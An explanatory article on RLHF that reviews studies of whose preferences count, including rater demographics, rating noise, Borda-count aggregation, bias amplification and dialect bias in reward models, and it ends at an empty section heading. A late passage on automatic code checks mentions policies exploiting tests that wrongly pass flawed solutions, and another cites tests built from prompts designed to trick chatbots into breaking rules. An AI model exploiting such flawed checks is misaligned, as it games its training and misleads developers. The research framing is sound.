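*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific that compared models in general conversation. Each of 23,404 people in the US and UK chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models. After at least three turns, they picked the better model or called a tie. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnic group and political affiliation, then adjusted the results to match census data.

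Age affected the model rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so a small change in votes could move a model several places. People also chose their own topics. If younger people asked more often for help with essays and older people for health advice, a model that was better at essays would rank higher among the young even if both groups had identical tastes. The results show that raters' age affects which model wins, but they don't show whether people of different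 ages would judge the same conversation differently.

Even a large project can have little data on some groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed a bigger release of HUMAINE with 174,000 votes. It narrowed the data to 15 models, which left 14,266 votes from one ethnic group and 1,392 from another. Fifteen models make 105 possible pairs, so the smaller group averaged only about 13 votes per pair.

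PRISM covers many more countries with far fewer people. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer, in order to capture the participants' own views.

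Participants largely agreed that qualities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Background somewhat influenced what people talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people. Across all topics and groups, 11% of the differences tested were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Most topics still attracted a mixture of people. When participants with different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed.

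Model rankings also varied by region. Llama-7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, Mistral-7B rose seven among those from Africa, and PaLM 2 fell four among Americans. Only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, 91 of them from South Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

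### Letting one group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks the model that everyone must use. They repeatedly drew groups of people from their US and UK samples, found the model that each group rated highest, and checked how well it suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Drawing from only one demographic tended to leave people outside it worse off. In the US sample, for instance, 100 men made a worse choice for the whole population than 100 people drawn from everyone.

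The choices of 100 white participants seemed to suit the US population as a whole slightly better than those of a mixed group of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction could therefore count a change as an improvement although it made the product worse for a minority. Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared.

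Because this simulation only covered the choice between finished models, it shows that the selection of raters can change which model a developer would release, but not how much the raters' preferences would change a model during training.

### Judgments of safety

The DICES data is better for isolating the effect of background because every rater in its main set judged the same 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white Americans across three age groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about each conversation, on topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. If a rater answered yes to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. Raters from India and the United States judged a second set of 990 conversations, but each rater judged only some of them.

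*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combined both sets and estimated how each trait affected the ratings while holding the others constant. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference by itself, but combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than white raters of either gender. Averaging across all women, or across all Asian raters, would partly cancel these differences.

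The gap between some groups also grew as the content became more serious. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe when experts considered it benign and a 53% chance when experts considered it extreme. For white raters, the chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But there were just ten Indigenous raters, from very different communities, and the model's estimated probability that this difference was large was only 23%.

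Other findings are harder to use. The paper calls age a strong predictor of ratings but contradicts itself about the direction, reporting in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe". In its model, measured characteristics account for about 28–30% of the variation in ratings, but they include the phase of data collection. The phases differed in their conversations and in where the raters lived, so that percentage cannot be read as the effect of demographics.

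Data cleaning may also have hidden some real differences between groups. The researchers looked for warning signs, including unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, to decide whose work to inspect and possibly remove. They checked each case by hand, but such a rule can still exclude careful raters with uncommon views, which makes groups look more alike.

### When the answers are too similar to reveal a difference

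A diverse pool of raters helps little if the answers they compare all express the same outlook. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person may want a reply that draws on their faith, while another wants a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, both have to choose among those, and the data won't show what the first person wanted.

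To find out how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests, such as for travel ideas or help with writing. The team had prepared some replies to express opposing values on two scales from international values research. One runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize personal autonomy.

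People's preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality was a poor predictor of any one person's preferences. The 21 language models varied much less. In English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41% of the human scores fell in that range.

The spread among human participants is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, or about seven per scale if the researchers divided them evenly. If people picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular replies to seven requests, their scores would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Random choices alone would therefore spread people around the middle, where most participants' scores fell. Checking whether each person's choices on half the requests predicted their choices on the other half would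 separate stable values from noise.

The finding about the models doesn't depend on the size of that spread. When a model produced four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If each answer has the same chance q of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one among n answers is:

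$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If a rater has a 15% chance of seeing a traditional answer among four, the chance that any one answer is traditional (q) is about 4%. At that rate, a rater would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. The researchers reached 60% with only four answers by asking a model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values".

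They then tested whether this variety affected what a model could learn. For opening prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better expressed a given value, and trained models on its choices. Models trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, expressed the target value hardly more often than before training. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers from a single model beat the original model in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment measures how much a model could learn from the data, not whether people would be happier with the trained models.

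Small measured differences between groups may therefore mean that the groups want much the same thing, or that the answers they rated were too similar to reveal their differences. PRISM recruited a wide range of people but did not fully avoid this problem.

### How little a demographic label predicts

Several studies suggest that knowing a rater's background helps little in predicting their ratings. Hu and Collier examined ten sets of ratings in which people judged whether a text was toxic, polite, ironic or socially acceptable. They estimated that the raters' recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, and less than 5% in seven of the ten sets. Some sets recorded attitudes and habits as well as demographics, so even these figures don't always reflect demographics alone.

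For comparison, the same kind of information explained about 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Party loyalty makes votes unusually predictable, but two people of the same age, gender and education can easily disagree about whether a joke is offensive.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It started with a model that learned to predict each person's toxicity ratings, then added components for that person's demographic groups. The additions did not significantly improve the predictions. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

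These studies are good evidence against using a few demographic labels instead of asking people what they think. They are weaker evidence about how people compare chatbot answers, because they mostly concern social media posts. Part of the unexplained variation arises because raters often contradict their own earlier judgments, and no description of a person could predict those reversals.

### Small averages and large gaps

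A low overall percentage is compatible with deep disagreement on a few subjects. Suppose two groups of equal size compare pairs of answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of each group that choose answer A. The share of the variation in choices on that pair explained by group membership is:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)^2}{4\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. Now take 100 pairs. On 95 of them, half of each group chooses A. The other five are about religion, and 80% of one group chooses A compared with 20% of the other. Group membership explains 36% of the variation on each of those five pairs and nothing on the rest, for an average of just 1.8%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that background hardly matters, although the groups are 60 points apart on religion.

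The usual statistical method can make the effect look even smaller. Hu and Collier's regressions gave each trait one fixed effect across all texts in a dataset. In the example, the first group chooses A only three percentage points more often than the second across all 100 pairs, and a fixed effect of that size explains less than 0.1% of the variation. If the first group preferred A on some religious questions and B on others, the measured effect could disappear. Hu and Collier acknowledge that their method ignores interactions and call it a weak baseline.

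A trait that barely helps predict an individual's ratings can still shift the average. If a trait divides raters into two equal groups and explains 3% of the variation in ratings, the groups' averages differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. Replacing a balanced pool with members of one group would then move the average by about 0.17 standard deviations. The random error in an average of 100 ratings is only about 0.1 standard deviations, and adding more raters from the same group would reduce that error without reducing the shift.

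Demographic labels are a poor basis for guessing what a particular user wants, which is a reason to be cautious about tailoring answers to someone's apparent age or ethnicity. The labels are still worth recording for a pool of raters, especially when questions touch on religion, politics or harm to a particular group. The example shows only that large gaps can exist even when average differences are small. Finding those gaps requires enough ratings from each group on each topic, which few datasets have.

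### Wanting different things, or reading a word differently

Even a clear gap between groups' ratings can have two explanations. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have lost their job, and raters compare a reply containing a plan for finding work with one that is mostly sympathy. Older raters call the plan more helpful, and younger raters choose the sympathy. The groups may want different things from a chatbot, or they may want the same mixture of advice and comfort but disagree on whether "helpful" means practical or supportive.

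Ghafouri and colleagues describe the second situation as a failure of measurement invariance, a term from psychological testing. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing for everyone who answers it. When a question lacks it, averaging the answers combines measurements of different things. If people want different things, a developer might offer different styles of reply. But if they read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question, because personalising the model would build the misunderstanding into it.

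Replacing "helpful" with narrower questions can help show whether groups of raters understand the word differently or want different replies. Raters could score two replies separately for practical advice and for comfort, then choose the one they would want to receive themselves. If the groups agree on these questions and differ only on "helpful", the word is the likely cause. If they still choose different replies for themselves, they probably want different things. Psychologists also use a statistical check called differential item functioning, which compares people from different groups who answer related questions similarly and looks for a single question on which they still differ.

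HUMAINE asked people to judge reasoning, style, the flow of conversation and trustworthiness separately from the overall winner. They chose a tie 65% of the time for "Trust, Ethics & Safety", compared with 10% for the overall winner. They may have seen no difference in safety between the models, since many everyday conversations don't test it, or they may not have understood what the category meant.

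The same doubt applies to an apparent difference between age groups. Petrova and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over called a tie in 12.5% of overall comparisons, compared with 9.7% for those aged 18 to 34, and described this as greater indecision. But older participants may have been just as sure of their opinions and needed a bigger difference before naming a winner. Yeh and colleagues found that differing thresholds were the most common reason for disagreement. Translation could also account for part of a gap between countries, because a word chosen to match "helpful" in Hindi or Portuguese may put more weight on kindness or on usefulness.

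## What training does to rating errors and minority views

Training data records a slip, a misunderstanding and a minority opinion in the same way, as a vote for one answer over another. The formulas for the reward and the policy can be used to calculate what training does to each. The calculations below assume unlimited ratings, a reward model that fits them exactly and a policy that balances reward and penalty optimally. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that the reference policy is equally likely to write either answer. Real training meets none of these conditions, and experiments with deliberately corrupted ratings show where that matters.

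### Random errors that fall unevenly

Suppose that a share P of careful raters would choose the better answer, and that accidents flip a share ε (epsilon) of all ratings. The recorded share becomes:

$$P_{\text{recorded}} = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P)$$

As with saboteurs among the raters, the answer that careful raters prefer still gets the higher reward when ε is below 0.5, but by a smaller margin. When ε is above 0.5, the other answer gets the higher reward.

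Suppose users write in two dialects. In both, 90% of careful raters would choose the better reply, but raters misread the second dialect more often.

| | First dialect | Second dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped ratings | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded share for the better reply | 82% | 66% |
| Reward gap | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| Better reply in the policy's output, β = 0.5 | 95% | 79% |

Speakers of the second dialect get the worse reply about one time in five, compared with about one time in twenty for speakers of the first. No rater in the example is prejudiced, and the errors don't favour any kind of reply, but random error is still unfair when it affects one group more than another.

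Extra ratings help only if the developer collects several for each pair and trains on the majority verdict. With five independent ratings per pair, the majority picks the better reply 96% of the time in the first dialect and 78% in the second. Spreading the extra ratings over new pairs would leave both reward gaps unchanged.

The size of the harm also depends on β. If β were 0.1, both groups would get the better reply more than 99% of the time. The example assumes that the reward model learns a separate gap for each dialect, which real reward models may not do.

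### Too few experts

On a hard question, raters can choose the wrong answer more than half the time if it looks more polished. Suppose experts choose the right answer 90% of the time and non-experts 40%. If a share s of the raters are experts, the right answer gets a share of 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) of the recorded choices, which exceeds one half only when s is above 0.2. If fewer than one in five raters are experts, the wrong answer gets the higher reward.

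Small changes in the pool then have large effects. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on ratings from a pool with 10% experts gives the right answer 12% of the time, compared with 88% for a pool with 30% experts. Majority voting lowers the 12% figure further, because the majority of 25 raters drawn at random from that pool is right only about 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a single rater.

The 40% figure is only illustrative. In Liu and colleagues' test of security judgments, developers mostly saw no difference between the programs, which would put them closer to 50%. But the example shows why an average error rate for a whole pool can mislead. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out that reliability depends on both the rater and how well that rater knows the topic, while standard RLHF assumes that all feedback comes from a single distribution. For example,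 a pool could have plenty of experts on Python but too few on encryption.

### A divided majority and a united minority

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of a majority group prefer answer A and 95% of a minority group prefer answer B. If a fraction m of the raters belong to the minority, the recorded share preferring A is 0.6(1 − m) + 0.05m.

| Minority's share of raters | Recorded share for A | A in the output, β = 1 | A in the output, β = 0.1 |
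|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 86% |

B wins narrowly when the minority makes up 20% of the raters, but A wins when it makes up 10%. The winner changes at about 18%, so if the group makes up a fifth of the users but only a tenth of the raters, demographic skew alone changes the outcome. In that case, at β = 0.1, the minority sees B, which 95% of its members prefer, only 14% of the time.

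The last column follows from combining the formulas for the reward and the policy. If a share p of the raters choose A, then:

$$\frac{P_{\text{policy}}(A)}{P_{\text{policy}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{reference}}(A)}{P_{\text{reference}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so the raters' odds of about 1.2 to 1 (0.545 to 0.455) become about 6 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same result for two answers and concludes that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority because it can raise preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power.

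That exaggeration is useful when the 45.5% have made a mistake. If A is the right answer to a factual question, a policy that gives it 86% of the time is more accurate than the raters were. But if the 45.5% hold a different view, the same setting of β does harm by suppressing it.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. They note that without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a 51% to 49% split in preferences is enough to make the model give only the majority's answer. This assumes the policy can reach the highest possible reward exactly.

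Their main argument is that the penalty creates a bias of its own, even if the reward represents the raters perfectly. Suppose the reference policy writes A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer B. At β = 1, the trained policy still writes A about 98% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes B about 98% of the time, and the 30% of raters who preferred A have almost no influence. The output matches the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference policy writes both answers equally often.

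Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven reference policies are by sampling two answers to each prompt from small open models and comparing their probabilities. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that length may be responsible, because each added word generally lowers a text's probability.

The probability of a single answer is weaker evidence about a model's opinions than it may seem, because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. One sentence in favour of a policy may be a million times more likely than one sentence against it, even if the model argues for each side about equally often. Measuring the collapse of a minority view would require adding up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

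Training does not always make a model's answers more concentrated than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses the same formula for the ideal policy and notes that the result depends on the reward, the reference policy and the human answers chosen as the target. For example, with β at 2 and a reference policy that favors neither answer, the raters' 54.5% would shrink to 52%.

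### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two answers, pooling ratings can produce a winner that most raters would reject in favour of another answer on offer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater was, how tired they were or which criterion they applied. They proved that when a single reward model learns from such ratings, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. For preference comparisons, this ranking is the same as ranking by:

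$$\text{Borda}(a) = \text{average of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b) \text{ over all other answers } b$$

Suppose a bereaved user asks for comfort and the model can write a religious reply (A), a warm secular reply (B) or a curt secular reply (C). The numbers below follow an example from one of their proofs.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
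| 30% | B | C | A |
| 10% | C | B | A |

A is the first choice of 60% of the raters and beats each of the other two replies by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which gives B a Borda count of 65%, against 60% for A and 25% for C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, if all three replies start out equally likely, the trained policy produces B 81% of the time and A 19%.

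Nearly everyone prefers the warm secular reply to the curt one. Because the formula gives each reply only one score, fitting this preference also raises B's score in comparisons with A. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have won with a reward gap of 0.41. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar case in which three of five people put blue first, yet red has the highest Borda score.

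The result also depends on how often each reply appears in the comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this explicit in its definition of the Borda count. In the example, B beats A whenever C makes up more than a quarter of the replies sampled. Zhang and colleagues found that language models rarely write answers that express traditional values, so a real set of comparisons could easily contain several weak secular replies for every religious one. Those extra replies could raise the score of the better secular reply without changing anyone's opinion of the religious one.

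Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the curt reply to the warm one, B's count would fall to 35% and A would win.

#### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified conditions under which pooling does no damage. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer, and that noise meets a mild condition, the reward ranks answers by their average value to raters. Ordinary rating mistakes may come close to such noise, but differences between groups usually don't, because a group tends to like or dislike particular answers.

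They give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Including the information would slightly annoy most users and greatly help a few, but the chatbot learns from the majority's votes to leave it out.

No method that uses only comparisons can always identify which response raters value more on average, however many comparisons it has. Suppose half the raters value response B at 3 points more than response A, and the other half value it at 1 point less. On average, B is 1 point better. In another population, half value B at 1 point more and half at 3 points less, so B is 1 point worse on average. Half the raters prefer B in both populations, so their comparisons look identical.

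The proof about the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of answers, and a score that can vary freely for each answer. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons for any one prompt, and they infer scores from similar texts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, adds that voting theory deals with a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of related answers, and the model itself changes while developers collect the data. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying a possible failure than for predicting how a particular chatbot will behave.

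#### Two criteria in one dataset

In an experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues made the rating criterion the hidden context. They trained reward models on Anthropic-HH comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They then tested each model on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
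|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs, far more often than the model trained on harmlessness alone. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in the original dataset, where the raters' criterion is often clear from the prompt. The researchers hid the criterion by having GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite one. They tested only reward models, not a policy trained with them.

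### Experiments with added errors

The formula for random flips works well in the simplest test. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, trained a reward model on repeated samples of a single comparison and flipped 20% or 40% of them. Without flips, the better answer would always have won, so the formula predicts that it should win 80% or 60% of the time. The reward model's estimated win rate settled close to these values.

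In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preference labels as correct, introduced errors into a chosen share of them, and used DPO to train a smaller model on the result. They then used the large reward model to measure the win rate, which is how often the smaller model's answers beat those it gave before training. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

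The simple formula produces a similar curve. With the experiment's β of 0.5, and assuming the better of two answers would always win if no labels were flipped, it predicts that the better answer makes up 99% of the output when 10% of labels are flipped, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The two measures aren't identical, but both imply that moderate random error does little damage until the share of flipped labels approaches one half. However, the formula underestimates the drop near 50%. It also predicts that training on completely random labels changes nothing, whereas in the experiment this made the model slightly worse.

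#### Where the order does not survive

A larger departure from the formula is in how the answers are ranked. Under the formula, flip rates below 50% shrink the reward gap but never change which answer has the higher reward, so choosing the highest-scoring of several answers should work equally well with or without flips. Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic-HH by having a reward model pick the best of 20 answers. They also trained policies with DPO. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with those from the model before preference training.

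| Method and model | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Best of 20, Qwen-3-1.7B | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Qwen-3-1.7B | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

The win rates of the chosen answers fell, and when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, the answers chosen by the Qwen reward model lost more often than they won. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found a comparable drop for a model trained with DPO, which agreed with the preferred answers 63.6% of the time without added flips and 55.2% of the time with 40% of the labels flipped.

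The most likely reason is that the data is limited. For a close pair, flips multiply the raters' lean by 1 − 2ε, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to detect it with the same confidence. A 20% flip rate requires about three times as many, and a 40% rate requires 25 times as many. In the dialect example, the dialect with 30% flips would need about four times as many comparisons as the one with 10%. A group whose language raters often misread is also likely to have fewer comparisons, so it may be at a disadvantage for both reasons.

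These percentages understate the total error, because the original ratings already contain mistakes. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of the comparisons used in training are wrong. But such estimates count disagreement with a reference judgment as error, and some of that disagreement may be honest difference of opinion.

#### Damage that accuracy hides

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of them. With 10% swapped, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered test pairs, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. Yet in 11% of those pairs, it preferred a different answer than the reward model trained without swaps. Some of those differences might occur between any two training runs.

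Wu also estimated what share of labels must be flipped to halve the average reward gap: 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula allows at most 25%, so the larger model held up better than the formula predicts. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to tests at 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and the larger model's halving point falls in the widest gap, between 30% and 50%.

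The effect of rating errors also depends on which comparisons contain them. Wu found that flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues found that the type of error made little difference, even when errors were more common on close pairs. The two results are compatible because Gao's raters never did worse than chance on a close pair, whereas Wu introduced a systematic bias by reversing every one of them.

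Real mistakes probably lie between these extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, so tests that flip labels evenly across a dataset may underestimate the harm from real mistakes.

### Biases that raters share

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) planted a shared bias in a dataset to test how DPO would affect it. They ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender (female or male) and a race (white or Black). Sixty simulated raters, each with a built-in preference for certain names, then judged pairs of answers. Before preference training, the models signed with each kind of name about equally often.

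After DPO, a small model put 96% of its probability on women's names and 99% on names associated with Black people. An eight-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same results. The race result also directly tests what happens to a minority view, because a third of the simulated raters leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the raters as a group chose the favoured name about 67% of the time, but the trained model used it 99% of the time. This agrees with the arithmetic for a low β. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment measures how training amplifies a bias, not how biased people are.

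Ferrara and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't reveal a bias of the raters as a group. Suppose that a rater adds an amount θ to the value of every answer with a certain feature. If every rater's θ falls by 1 and the true value of the feature rises by 1, the predicted choices all stay the same. The data can show that one rater likes the feature more than another does, but someone has to use other evidence to decide whether the raters as a group are biased or the feature really makes answers better.

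Results from real raters match the formulas less closely. In MultiPref, a public dataset with judgments from 227 people, raters favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown by almost the same margin, about 73% to 27%. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, an increase of a third. But the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. Equal margins in the ratings therefore don't guarantee equal changes in behaviour. Long answers also often contain headings and lists, so the raw margins may not measure separate preferences.

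Methods designed for random errors can fail when raters share the same error. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels based on answer length to create a preference for short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, a version of DPO built to resist errors did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Errors in automatic checks

The difference between random and systematic error still matters when tests replace raters of code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an imperfect automatic check and finds that learning goes in the right direction as long as the check passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones. If random mistakes flip an otherwise perfect check's results at the same rate ε for correct and incorrect answers, the two pass rates differ by 1 − 2ε, which again reaches zero at ε = 50%. Below that rate, the mistakes mainly change how long learning takes.

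Faulty tests rarely make random errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Such tests accept the same wrong solution every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiments, which flip test results at random, don't model persistent errors of this kind.

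*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while false passes that a policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse.

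## Bias measured in reward models

In RLHF, raters influence the policy only through the reward model, so training can pass a bias in the reward model on to the policy. A reward model is also easier to examine than a chatbot. A chatbot asked about abortion or immigration may refuse to answer, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. Elle (2025) points out in *Reward Model Perspectives* that a reward model avoids much of this trouble because it scores any text. A researcher can write out every possible answer, including some that a chatbot would never produce, and see which scores highest. The format of the question may still affect the scores, and Elle's main experiments used only one format.

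Comparing reward model scores across different prompts can mislead, because only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared average scores across prompts in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They gave eight reward models the titles and abstracts of research papers from eight fields, such as physics and economics, with 2,000 papers per field. Every model scored some fields significantly higher than others, and the researchers interpreted this as unfairness between occupational groups.

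But each abstract answered a different prompt, so part of the difference may be meaningless. The paper's summary measure divides the largest gap between fields by the average score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point. For one reward model, the result was −112%. Comparing answers to the same prompt is safer, as is checking whether a change of dialect or identity reverses the ranking of two answers.

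### African American Language

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 reward models handle AAL, using RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. A reward model is right when it scores the preferred answer higher.

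The researchers translated the prompts and answers into AAL with software that applies two sets of rules. One set changes the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The other respells words to reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, AAL speakers had found each grammar rule at least 91.4% accurate. They had rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

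Mire and colleagues first removed the programming items, which reduced the test from 2,985 items to 1,843. Translating a keyword can break a program, and a low score might then reflect the broken code. The results therefore don't cover people who ask for code in AAL. Translating the request but not the code would fill that gap.

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated items. Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, with an average of four, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. On the PIN question, one reward model favoured a refusal in mainstream English, but after translation it favoured an answer that gave the PIN as "1234". Another item was a request for help with blood test results, worded identically in both versions. In mainstream English, the reward model favoured an answer that recommended a health professional, but in AAL it favoured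 one that cheerfully offered to interpret the results.

Those examples are selected failures, so the average is more informative. With a four-point drop, training would more often push the policy towards the worse answer when the conversation is in AAL, which could produce a quality-of-service gap. This assumes that the better answer stays better after translation. RewardBench is also an imperfect record of human judgment, because some of its answers are labelled "preferred" only because they come from a stronger model than the rejected ones.

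#### Text written by people

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores that reward models gave the same text in the two varieties. On RewardBench, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. The effect sizes (average differences in standardised units) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The result was different for 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream versions by human translators. Of the 17 reward models, 11 favoured AAL in these pairs, nine of them significantly, and the other six significantly favoured mainstream English. Most effects were small, but they ranged from 0.65 in favour of AAL to 0.34 in favour of mainstream English.

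Mire and colleagues reasonably give more weight to RewardBench, because the tweets had no prompts and don't resemble chatbot answers. But the translation software turned "upload" into "uploat" in RewardBench's blood test answer, and a reward model might penalise that as a typing error, whatever the dialect. Every reward model also scored the translated version lower on RewardBench, where it was the AAL text, and most did so on the tweets, where it was the mainstream text. Some of the apparent dialect preference could therefore be a preference for original over translated text. Pairs of chatbot-style answers written by AAL speakers would be a better test.

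#### Replies in the user's own dialect

All 17 reward models scored the mainstream English reply higher even when the prompt was in AAL, with an average effect size of 0.57. The average was 0.62 when the prompt was in mainstream English, so the user's dialect made little difference. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL prompts in mainstream English.

This finding depends on the same machine translations, and it is unclear whether users would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is harder to defend, since users who write in AAL don't want less safe answers.

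### Whose opinions score highest

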